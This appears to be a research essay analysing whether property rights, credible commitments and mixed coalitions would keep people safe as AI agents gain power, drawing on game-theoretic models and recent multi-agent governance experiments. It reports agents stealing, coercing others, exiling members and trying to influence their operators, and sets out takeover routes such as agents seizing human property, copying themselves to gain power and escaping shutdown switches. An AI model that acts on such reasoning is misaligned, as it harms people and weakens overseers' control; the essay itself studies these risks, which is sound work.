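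The calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just require more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The discount has to be below 0.06% per round for trade to be worth more. For an agent that discounts the future by 5% a year, lasting peace is worth about twenty years of gains from trade, and a large enough gain from attacking could still outweigh that. The gains from trade would also shrink as people's work became less valuable.

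Even when trade is worth more, each side has reason to attack if it expects the other to. The more trade is worth in total, the less sure each side has to be that the other will trade. It has to be 99.9% sure if trade is worth 5,001, more than 50% sure at 6,000, and about 17% sure at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous. People could otherwise take everything the systems produced, so giving that up would be a believable sign that they meant to trade.

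Because war is destructive, both sides also have a reason to compromise. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. But if the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, they would expect about 98% from fighting, and people could hope to keep at most about 2% in a peaceful split.

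The model treats all AI systems as one player, so it doesn't show whether agents that trade with each other would also protect people. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem. They warn that the incentives could fail if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, and they oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce.

### Property rights for AI agents only

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be many AI systems of comparable ability, since one might outgrow the rest or several might combine. But they argue that even if there were many, the agents could protect one another's property without protecting people's. Two agents that agree not to take each other's things need not agree that most of the Earth belongs to people. Nor would one agent distrust another for taking human property, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen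 in his own barn.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options, and the human inhabitants are supposed to obey. They cannot say when or how, but they predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power. They expect that AI agents would likewise end up with it in a world where people legally own almost everything but have become far less capable than the agents.

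Mice cannot hire lawyers or complain to a newspaper, so the example makes the owners weaker than people would initially be. It also leaves out the fear Assadi relies on, because an agent might expect to become obsolete, while no human in the city expects to become a mouse.

The risk needed to deter an AI agent from seizing human property depends on how property is divided between people and agents. Suppose an agent could take its share of human property without a fight, but doing so might undermine property rights in general, and the agent would then later lose everything it had. The table shows how high that risk must be for the agent to leave people alone.

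| Agent's own property | Its share of human property | Risk needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Agents would be most tempted to rob people when people own nearly everything, as they do now. The temptation shrinks as agents acquire property of their own, which supports Assadi's proposal to let them do so early. In the last row, even a slight fear of each other would be enough to stop agents from robbing people. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, robbing people would give agents no reason to fear each other, and they would gain by taking even the smallest human fortune.

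### Whether agents would fear being next

Assadi answers in AXRP that agents will differ in ability and that newer ones will overtake older ones. Suppose people are the least capable group and there are three more capable kinds of agent, A, B and C, with C the most capable. If B and C seize human property because people have become useless, the A agents may wonder who will be useless next. Filan objects that the agents could take property only from those who are no longer useful, which would spare the A agents because they still work. Assadi replies that the A agents will also stop being useful one day but will still own their savings. A rule that lets others take property from the useless is therefore bad for anyone who expects to become useless.

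This is a good reply if agents become obsolete. But an agent might expect its owner or its own earnings to pay for upgrades. Assadi asks why people could not have upgrades too. Filan thinks AI systems would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it from the start. If he is right, the agents would have less reason to expect that what happened to people would later happen to them.

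The most capable agents might not fear obsolescence. Filan imagines that they do 60% of all work, weaker agents do 40% and people do none. Assadi argues that the strongest agents would still have to worry about a "general strike" by the weaker ones, who might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing a seizure. But the strong agents could seize the weaker agents' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker agents could destroy the computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple tasks. Neither can say whether the threat of a strike would work. Either way, people would be relying on weaker agents to strike for their own reasons.

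Filan also asks why people do not already follow the reasoning that Assadi expects of agents. People kill pigs even though more capable AI systems may one day have power over people. Assadi responds that pigs do not themselves respect a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them. To the first point, Filan replies that agents are supposed to restrain themselves towards us because they fear other agents, so our own good behaviour should not matter. To the second, he replies that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, although they think about this often. This is weak evidence about AI agents, but it suggests that a stronger party often behaves much the same even when it expects to become the weaker one.

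### Gradual integration and mixed coalitions

Assadi also argues that agents may never face people as a separate group. He thinks AI systems learn skills in a different order from people, so a model might solve olympiad mathematics problems before it can reliably book a flight. His examples from January 2026 will date quickly, but uneven progress would give agents a reason to work alongside people for some time. Agents would open accounts, sign contracts and save money under existing law, and would still be using that law when they no longer needed human help.

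The argument would fail if one system suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, because it would have no other agents to reassure. Assadi considers how AI systems might bring this about by improving their own software. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled the process with a number *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi gives about even odds that *r* has recently been above 1. But chips and outside data would be in short supply during a software explosion, so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%. That figure is a personal guess based on noisy estimates, and much of his case depends on it.

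If progress is gradual, an agent at a power company may have more in common with its human colleagues than with an agent at a rival firm. Assadi therefore asks why a conflict would set all AI systems against all people, when mixed groups could form on both sides. He thinks denying AI systems any rights could unite them, and gives the example of slave revolts such as Haiti's, where the former slaves' leader ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

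He also compares a person among AI agents to an ice-cream seller in an economy with Amazon. The seller may not understand how Amazon's legal and software systems work, but Amazon does not take his cart. The example shows that very unequal parties can live under one law. But the seller also has a vote, police who would come if he called, and a court that depends on neither him nor Amazon. If the agents staffed the police and the courts, a person would be relying on the agents' restraint in a way that the seller does not rely on Amazon's.

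Mixed coalitions could also break up as people became less useful to them. A power company that employs people and is partly owned by them will probably oppose a law that robs people. Once it employs none and agents own most of it, it loses less from such a law. It may still fear for its own property, as before, but its remaining ties to people give it little further reason to oppose the law.

Filan also warns that property rights might be hard to restore once someone has violated them. He supposes that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone. If the systems chose independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39% among 100 systems and 92% among 500. A single theft need not destroy property rights, since people steal every day and others usually punish them. The danger is a theft that others think they can safely imitate, and copies of one model might all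 conclude this at the same time.

### What the historical cases support

Yudkowsky and Soares note that people did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, of other human cultures. The dodo example shows little, because dodos could not claim property or bargain over it. Conquest is a closer comparison, and Assadi argues that even conquerors have rarely seized everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and until 1948. He adds in AXRP that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the people instead.

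In each of these cases, the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Princes and nobles helped them rule, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. The cases support the view that useful people keep some property, but Assadi needs a case where conquerors had no use for people and still spared them for fear of what others would conclude.

The removal of the Cherokee tests that fear more directly. In Assadi's account, the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, took up the farming methods President Jefferson had encouraged, and adopted a government similar to the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and the United States forced the Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma, under a removal policy that President Jackson's administration had adopted. Assadi argues that this was irrational even for the United States, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises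 and made later wars more costly.

That harm may have been real, but it came from other tribes. Settlers kept trusting each other's land titles, even for land that had belonged to the Cherokee. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead. The case supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than Assadi, because a society took property from a group that had treaties and a favourable court ruling while property among its own members remained secure.

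Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century the clearest case of a total seizure that was rational for those who carried it out. He says the colonists could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. This is doubtful, since the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded many of the surviving Tasmanians to give up fighting through talks, and the government then exiled them to an island. He also says the Tasmanians died out, but they have many living descendants. If talks were possible, the case is worse for people than Assadi allows, because the Tasmanians' ability to negotiate did not protect their land.

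Assadi concludes that people are in most danger if a powerful and sharply separate society of AI systems suddenly meets human society. The cases fit this, since settlers and colonists mostly robbed people they regarded as outsiders. But the Cherokee had spent decades adapting to American law, and Georgia still treated them as outsiders when it wanted their land. Gradual integration would protect people only if those who controlled the law kept treating them as members of society.

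### Owners without a vote

If Assadi is right, the city's residents could keep their houses and shares without any say in how the city is run. Salib and Goldstein consider a similar case with the roles reversed, asking whether AI systems would need political rights to protect their property. They point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. Governments rarely tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end a profitable trade. In the published version, Salib and Goldstein call political rights for AI systems "probably superfluous". If agents governed the city, the same reasoning would protect people's property but give them no part in government.

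A resident who owns a house can refuse a private buyer, but not a law that allows the city to buy the whole street at market price for a data centre. Even if the agents pay promptly and generously, she has no vote on whether the city needs the data centre more than the street. The agents could also change the rules on inheritance, noise or the use of electricity without taking anything that legally counts as her property.

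Company shares are property that carries votes, so if people owned most of the shares in the companies that ran the agents, they could appoint the directors. But suppose that people's companies start with 90% of all corporate wealth and grow by 5% a year, while companies that the agents own grow by 20%. People's companies would hold about 70% of the wealth after ten years and 38% after twenty, even if nobody broke a law or took anyone's shares. Shareholders also vote only on their own company's affairs, and the agents could rewrite company law.

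Property rights would do even less for people who own very little. Patel relies on governments continuing to tax AI systems to support them, so someone has to keep choosing to do so. His comparison with pensioners leaves out that pensioners vote, and that the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. A reader who replied to Patel makes the same point about power, adding that groups that lost economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely kept political power.

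Alaskans are protected by other Americans' fear of being next, but they also elect two senators, and the Constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Residents under a government of agents would have no such vote. The agents could raise the yearly tax on land from 2% to 20% without invalidating a single deed. Salib and Goldstein argue that agents would hold back because heavy taxes end a profitable trade, but this would protect residents only as long as they had something the agents wanted to buy.

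## When a stronger party keeps a promise to share power

People might try to protect their vote by getting a promise early. While a city's agents still depend on its engineers and can still be switched off, they might promise the council a permanent veto over the budget. If, twenty years later, the agents no longer need the engineers and the council can no longer switch them off, the veto will last only as long as the agents have reasons to honor it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and have reason, to break it. It can do harm long before anyone breaks a promise, because people who expect the agents to go back on their word may prefer to act while they are still strong.

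### Why people might act while they still could

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight even when they agree on who would probably win. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to trust its rival to respect that division once the rival grows stronger.

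Suppose people and AI agents divide a prize worth 1 in each of 11 periods. A conflict would destroy a fifth of the prize in every remaining period, and the winner would keep the rest. People would win with a probability of 0.6 now, but only 0.1 from the second period onwards. If they start a conflict now, they can expect a total of 0.6 × 0.8 × 11 = 5.28.

If people wait, the agents can give them at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, people could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 from a conflict, so they would accept that much, and the agents would have no reason to offer more. Peace is then worth at most 1.8 to people, far less than acting now.

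An early conflict leaves both sides worse off than splitting every prize evenly. An even split would give each side 5.5, while the agents can expect only 3.52 from an early conflict. The agents would be willing to promise the even split, but after the first period, keeping the promise would leave them with 5, while offering people 0.8 would leave them with 9.2. People can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise.

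Nobody in the example is mistaken or enjoys conflict. The declining side acts because of the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it does not fear an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a more generous limit on what a stronger side can believably offer. In the last ten periods, the agents could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 from a conflict. They would never accept less, but they might accept exactly that and leave people the other 2.8. Peace would then be worth up to 3.8 to people, which is still less than 5.28. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could take by force grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. Here the agents' amount grows by 3.68, from 3.52 to 7.2, and peace saves only 2.2.

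The condition depends on how fast people's chance of winning falls, as well as how far. Suppose it falls by the same total amount, but in ten equal steps, from 0.6 in the first period to 0.1 in the last. The agents can then keep the peace by offering people 0.88 of the first prize, 0.80 of the second, and so on, with each offer 0.08 lower than the one before. These offers add up to 5.28, so people never gain by resisting, and they end up with 0.08 of the last prize. Gradual disempowerment could follow this pattern. It may never give people the reason to act that a sudden change would, even though it leaves them just as weak.

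Some concessions also change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Giving agents control of a city's payment system would be a similar concession. A council might be happy for agents to make payments but afraid of what they could demand afterwards. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the sides cannot divide the concession finely enough. The city could hand over payments one department at a time, which would avoid a confrontation but might eventually leave the council just as dependent on the agents.

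The historical evidence for these arguments is suggestive. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made the Germans more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his reasoning to states that might attack a rival before it develops superintelligence. People facing a sudden rise in the power of AI agents would have a similar motive.

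Fearon also describes a way out in which the rising side limits its own strength. Suppose the agents put enough of their computers under human control to keep people's chance of winning at 0.55. People could then expect 4.4 from a later conflict and would accept peace for 0.88 of the first prize. The agents would end up with 5.72 instead of 3.52. But people would need to be sure that the agents could not take the computers back, because a promise to stay weak has the same problem as any other promise.

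### Why a vote was more believable than a payment

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use a commitment problem to explain why ruling elites extended the right to vote. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of research on dictatorships, summarises their account. A rich elite governs a poor majority that wants more redistribution but can threaten a revolution only occasionally. When the threat arises, the elite can offer money, but the majority knows that the payments will stop once the threat has passed, so the offer may not be enough to prevent a revolution. If the elite extends the vote instead, the majority can win elections and set taxes every year, including years when it could not have revolted.

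For example, suppose a revolution would bring the poor an average of 20 a year, and the elite can pay them at most 50 in any year when they threaten to revolt. If they can threaten a revolution one year in ten, the payments average only 5 a year, so the elite has to offer the vote or face a revolution. If they can do so every other year, the payments average 25, and the elite can buy them off without giving up any authority. A group that is rarely dangerous may therefore get the vote where a more dangerous one might get only money.

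People who are about to lose their leverage over AI agents resemble the second group, the repair crews whose replacements will be ready in three years. Both have good reason to ask for authority now and turn down a generous payment.

An elite can still take the vote back by staging a coup, but it has to bear the losses from the violence. A vote is better for the poor than a promise because the elite has to fight to take it away, whereas without a vote the poor have to fight to get anything.

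In the earlier example, once people's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, they can get only 0.8 of the remaining ten prizes if they have to start the conflict, but they can keep up to 2.8 if they already hold a share and the agents have to start a conflict to take it. An equal share still wouldn't last, because the agents would expect 7.2 from fighting and only 5 from sharing. It would become self-enforcing only if a conflict destroyed more than about 44% of the prize, since a 90% chance of winning what was left would then be worth less than half the original prize.

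Agents that ran the police and the banks might be able to abolish a vote with very little risk or effort. Human elites needed soldiers to carry out a coup and faced the risk that the poor would become dangerous again, but AI agents may face neither constraint. The account is also only one explanation of why elites shared power. Meng and colleagues describe another, in which rising capitalists pressed landowners for the vote to protect their own assets from seizure. An elite that faces a believable threat may also choose repression, because a full extension of the vote gives the majority control of all later policy.

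### How people could be useful to a weaker agent

So far, the agents have acted as one side. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines who ends up ruling when several parties of unequal strength cannot make binding promises to one another.

Each member of the group has a fixed amount of power, which might come from money, weapons or supporters. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the total power can remove the others, who lose everything and never return. In the simplest version, the members who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants to be in a ruling coalition with as little total power as possible, because that makes the member's own share larger.

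A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to remove the rest. The definition is recursive, so one starts with single members, who always count as self-enforcing, and works up to larger coalitions. The stable ruling coalition is the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power that can still remove everyone else. If no such coalition exists, the whole group stays together.

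Suppose three AI agents have power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove its partner. The weaker agent in any pair therefore has reason to refuse, so all three stay together.

If people join as a single party with power of 1.5, the total becomes 13.5, so a coalition needs more than 6.75 to remove the others. Any three of the four parties have enough.

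| Coalition | Total power | Strongest member's power | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, agents 3 and 4 | 8.5 | 4 | Yes |
| People, agents 3 and 5 | 9.5 | 5 | No |
| People, agents 4 and 5 | 10.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 5 | Yes |

People and agents 3 and 4 form the weakest self-enforcing coalition, so they rule and agent 5 is excluded. The two agents together hold 7 of the coalition's 8.5 units of power and could easily remove people too. But agent 4 would then hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could remove agent 3, so agent 3 needs people for protection.

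People would have 18% of the power in this coalition, but perhaps more than 18% of the influence. If the coalition made everyday decisions by majority, any two of its three members could settle a matter, so people would have as much voting power as either agent.

If people have a power of only 0.5, they are too weak to protect anyone. In a coalition of people with agents 3 and 4, agent 4 would have 4 of the coalition's 7.5 and could remove both of the others. Agent 3 is safer with agents 4 and 5, so the three agents rule without people.

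People can also be too strong. If they had a power of 6, their coalition with agents 3 and 4 would have a total power of 13. The three agents together have only 12, so each gets a larger share by ruling without people.

| People's power | Stable ruling coalition |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Agents 3, 4 and 5 |
| 1.5 | People, agents 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Agents 3, 4 and 5 |
| 13 | People alone |

Apart from exact ties, people belong to the ruling coalition if their power is between 1 and 5, or if it exceeds the agents' combined power. People whose power is 6 would do better to give up a quarter of it, because with 4.5 they would be back in the coalition and have 39% of its power. In later work on juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin likewise find that members may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition.

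This gives people a reason for hope even if agents are not kind and do not need human labour. Agent 3 would even have reason to resist if agent 5 tried to push people's power below 1, because it gets 35% of the prize when it rules with people and agent 4, but only 25% when it rules with agents 4 and 5. But this protects people only if agent 3 looks ahead. If it cared only about its immediate share, it would help agent 4 remove everyone else, since 3 out of 7 is more than 3 out of 8.5. Agent 4 would then remove agent 3. The later work also finds that ruling coalitions act more in this short-sighted way when their members care little about the future.

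The protection also depends on agents 3 and 4 being unable to trust each other. If they could bind themselves never to remove each other, for instance by jointly building a successor, they would hold 7 of the total power of 13.5 and could drop both people and agent 5. People would then need a power of at least 2 to deny the pair a majority. If all three agents could bind themselves this way, people would need at least 12. Better cooperation among agents could push people out of government even if no agent became stronger.

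### Which concessions last

Meng and colleagues ask when a dictator's promise to share power is believable. They count an arrangement as power-sharing only if it both shares benefits and shifts power, so that the ruler would be worse off for breaking it. Saudi Arabia gives citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to hold the government to the bargain. AI agents that gave people comfort but no authority would be offering much the same deal.

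Institutions can penalize a stronger party for breaking its promise to share power. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown could not finance the government without Parliament. Budgets lasted one year and did not default to the previous year's, so the Crown had to return to Parliament each year. A budget that expires helps whichever side would be harmed less by going without it. In the earlier example of the parks budget, a similar rule weakened people, because rejecting the agents' proposal left the parks with no money.

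An outside court can also protect a deal. Meng and colleagues give the example of the American South, where one-party state governments could not risk defying a 1944 Supreme Court ruling against whites-only primary elections. These states answered to a federal government they did not control. Agents that controlled every level of government would have no such authority above them.

A ruler cannot make a believable promise to share power through an institution that is too weak to stop him from taking the power back. Meng and colleagues call this problem a "Catch-22". Sudan's military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but it was still in power in 2022. Parties that a president creates while in office are typically his instruments, while parties that existed before the regime took power can limit what he does. By analogy, a council that is older than the agents and has its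 own staff and money would protect people better than an assembly the agents set up for them.

Rulers may also refuse to share power through an institution if they foresee that a small concession could grow until they have given up more than they intended. Agents might reject even a narrow human veto if they expected people to use it to win wider powers.

If institutions are weak, the weaker side needs some force of its own. A ruler can let a rival run the defence ministry, or let former rebels keep their weapons. In Iraq, the Kurdish militia made it riskier for Baghdad to break its agreements on regional autonomy. But the Kurds' own government and army also helped them to break away in practice when Baghdad was weak, after the wars of 1991 and 2003. If the human council could shut the agents down, it would pose a similar threat, since it could do so even to agents that had respected its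 veto. Agents would have reason to accept a shutdown switch only if they trusted the council not to use it that way.

Meng and colleagues set out three conditions for a calculating ruler to share power:

- the other side can punish a refusal
- it will hold back if the ruler does share
- the ruler is willing to accept the constraints and the lost income

A weaker party can punish a broken promise without violence. Many medieval European monarchs gave towns seats in parliament because merchants could hide their wealth from tax collectors. Courts in China enforce the law better in regions dominated by foreign investors, who can take their money elsewhere. People whose work the AI agents no longer needed could not make a comparable threat. Even when sharing power would keep a ruler safe, he may prefer to take everything for some years and risk being overthrown later.

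Paine finds that a ruler can survive without sharing power when challengers are inherently weak or inherently strong, and has reason to consider sharing it only with those in between. Paine's model differs from the coalition model, but both imply that becoming stronger does not always improve a group's chances of being included.

A shared history may also help. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels tend to last because their leaders share power with military commanders. The leaders had to give these commanders real control to win battles, and years of fighting together made later deals believable. People and agents might build similar trust by governing a city together for many years. But the comparison holds only if people had real control during those years, and it is imperfect because the commanders usually had troops of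 their own.

It is often hard to tell why a power-sharing deal lasts. If a threat of force deters a ruler from breaking the deal, the force is never used, and the deal looks just like one that everyone keeps out of respect for the rules. The difference would matter greatly to people whose threat was fading, because the deal could outlast their strength only if it rested on respect for the rules. Meng and colleagues regard it as an open question whether regimes can move from deals that rest on threats to deals that rest on respect for the rules.

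### How AI agents differ from dictators

In the coalition model, each party's power is fixed, but AI agents could increase theirs by copying themselves onto more computers. Suppose people with power 1.5 rule alongside two agents with power 3 and 4, and the stronger agent makes enough copies to raise its power to 4.6. It now has more power than the other two combined and can remove both. Copying could also cause the sudden shifts in power that lead to conflict in Powell's account, and people might not notice the copies in time to respond. A defeated agent could also return from a backup, so the others would gain less by removing it.

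People or other agents could also change an agent's values. An agent might sincerely promise to keep the council's veto, then lose its reason to do so when someone retrains it. A dictator's promise depends on one person's character, which probably won't change overnight. An agent might also be able to redesign itself to keep a promise, which no dictator can do, but people would need a reliable way to check the result.

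Dictators also need soldiers and tax collectors to obey them, and any of these people may turn against them. Much of the research on authoritarian power-sharing is about how rulers try to manage this danger. AI agents with their own machines for policing and production could avoid it, so lasting concessions may be rarer under them than they have been in human history.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the models mostly assume that rulers want as much income and power as they can get. An agent that is easy to please might keep a deal that a dictator would break. If half the prize is worth 95% as much to it as the whole, it has no reason to fight people for the rest unless its chance of winning is above 95%. In the earlier example its chance is 90%, so an equal split would be self-enforcing, even though people would very likely lose a fight. Retraining could undo this by making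 the agent care more about the other half.

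## What happened when agents governed in experiments, alone and with people

Researchers have begun to let AI agents write laws, choose leaders and expel one another. These experiments test whether agents drop partners as readily as the coalition models assume. In four recent simulations, agents governed themselves without human members. These simulations can show how agents treat a member who obstructs them, but not whether they would treat a person the same way. Two other experiments put people and AI systems in the same groups. In a third, people bargained with players they believed were AI systems, although every player was human.

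### How well agents govern themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five AI agents a simulated fishery to run, in an environment called GovSim-SelfGovern. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if it runs out of both fish and savings. After each catch, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the software enforces the law in every later round. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or exile an agent.

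Rehm ran the game five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and compared agents that could pass laws with agents that could only talk. A community counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and no member starved, even if it had exiled a member.

| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
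| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant lake, nine more communities out of 40 succeeded when agents could make laws. This difference is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). In the smallest lake, only one more community succeeded. A catch of 28 would have fed exactly four agents there, so a group could have kept the others alive by exiling one member early enough, but most groups never did.

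Agents can also do worse under rules they write themselves than under rules from outside. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared the two in 180 runs with groups of six agents, all using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some groups could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. Others received a constitution from a search program that had used a language model to rewrite the rules many times and kept the highest-scoring versions. A third set had no constitution. In every group, an automated overseer eliminated the weakest performer every ten turns.

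In one of the three games, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all six contribute everything, each gets 15 back, but a player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends up with 22.5. Under the constitution from the search, agents were to contribute all their tokens and spend one token punishing a player who had not. Groups with this constitution scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules. The highest possible score was about 0.6. The imposed rules also did better than self-written ones in a game about gathering resources, but neither kind of constitution helped when agents traded privately in pairs.

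Niranjani and colleagues then changed the first game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. If six players each paid in 10 tokens, they got back 7.5 each, but the imposed rules still required them to pay. Groups under the imposed rules scored 0.477, and groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536.

The comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because the search directly optimised the score that decided the contest, and the agents had to vote on proposals without debating them first. Niranjani and colleagues also go too far in concluding that self-governing groups are reluctant to penalise their own members. They emphasise that no agent in 30 runs proposed paying to punish a free-rider, but only ten of those runs used the game in which players could pay to punish, and one of the rules the agents wrote was a 5% penalty for low contributions. Rehm's agents often drafted much harsher laws.

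The changed game matters more for people who write rules for agents. A city with an excellent charter for its budget agents might still need someone with the authority to amend it when circumstances change. If only the agents notice the change in time, the city will have a good reason to let them amend the charter.

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* is a platform where agents can live together for weeks. The company set up five towns of ten agents, with the same roles and tools in each, and ran them for up to 15 days. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes and all survived. Those running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes and died out in about four days. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes over the 15 days. GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but neglected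 their own survival and were all dead within a week. Each town was run only once, so chance may explain much of the difference between them.

The agents in the Claude town also rarely disagreed when they voted. According to Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026), they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved 98% of the time, compared with 55–85% in the Gemini town. That is fewer than six votes per proposal, so on average more than four of the ten agents did not vote. The agents may have settled their differences before voting, or they may have had few to begin with because they were copies of one model.

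A human minority would have had little influence in such a town. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) reports that proposals needed 70% support to pass. If four people joined the ten agents and everyone voted, the agents could pass anything they all wanted, with 71% of the vote. It would take five people, all voting no, to block a proposal the agents all supported.

In the fifth town, which mixed agents from different developers, Claude agents began to steal from and coerce others, although they had been peaceful among themselves. Tests of a model among its own copies may therefore be of little use for predicting how it would treat outsiders. The only people involved in any of the towns were the operators, who watched from outside. Some agents tried to find out whether messages posted in the town could influence the operators' decisions.

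### Whom agents vote to exclude

About one in six proposals by Rehm's agents would have exiled a member named in the software's preview, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed. In the smallest lake, most of them would have removed two or more members at once, often including the proposal's own author. Agents that a proposal would have removed voted for it only 6% of the time. More surprisingly, the agents it would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, which is not how members behave in the coalition models.

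The vote was an important protection against exile. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every exile law took effect, compared with 3.4% under majority rule. Only 15% of the communities without a vote succeeded, so removing it did not solve the food problem either.

To find out what decided the votes, Rehm varied how the exile clause worked in a law from one of the games. Agents approved the law 8.3% of the time when it removed a member immediately and the preview named that member. They approved it 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of them mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not simply missed the clause. In the smallest lake, agents approved the delayed exile about as often as a law of the same form that helped the member instead.

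A law could exclude people in the same way without mentioning them. Suppose the agents on a mixed council propose that any member who misses three votes in a row loses their seat. Agents can vote at any hour within seconds, so the rule would probably unseat only people, but nobody would lose a seat on the day it passed. Rehm's agents voted about other agents, so the comparison is uncertain. Still, his results suggest that agents who would reject a motion to remove the human members might accept this rule.

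Approval of a delayed exile also fell by 38.6 percentage points when the voter was named as the future victim, but by only 5.5 points when another agent was named. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own exile laws 85% of the time when they exiled another agent and 3% of the time when they exiled the agent that had written them. Members' own votes protected them much more than other members' concern did, and people without a vote would have only that concern to rely on.

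Telling agents about procedural rules reduced their support for exiling another agent more than telling them about the harm it would cause. Approval fell by 28 points when Rehm told voters that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed in the case before them. It fell by 10 points when he told them that the exiled agent would not survive. A right to a hearing might therefore protect people better than an appeal to their welfare, at least with models like these. Agents reported ethical concerns on over 90% of ballots in every version, however they voted, so their stated concerns are a poor guide to their votes.

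None of this shows that the agents have a stable character. In the smallest lake, agents accepted exile 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. In Emergence World, an agent named Mira voted for its own removal after deciding that it had become a source of instability. Whoever writes the agents' instructions may have more influence over who stays in the group than whoever chooses the model.

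Members were also less likely to be removed when there was more to share. When the treasury started with 100 units, 11 of 40 communities in the smallest lake succeeded, and ten of them kept all five members. When Rehm instead let the models reason at length before proposing laws and voting, the reasoning also helped communities succeed. Eleven did, but all of them had removed at least one member. Agents with enough resources to support everybody would have less reason to remove people.

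### When leaving is the only protection

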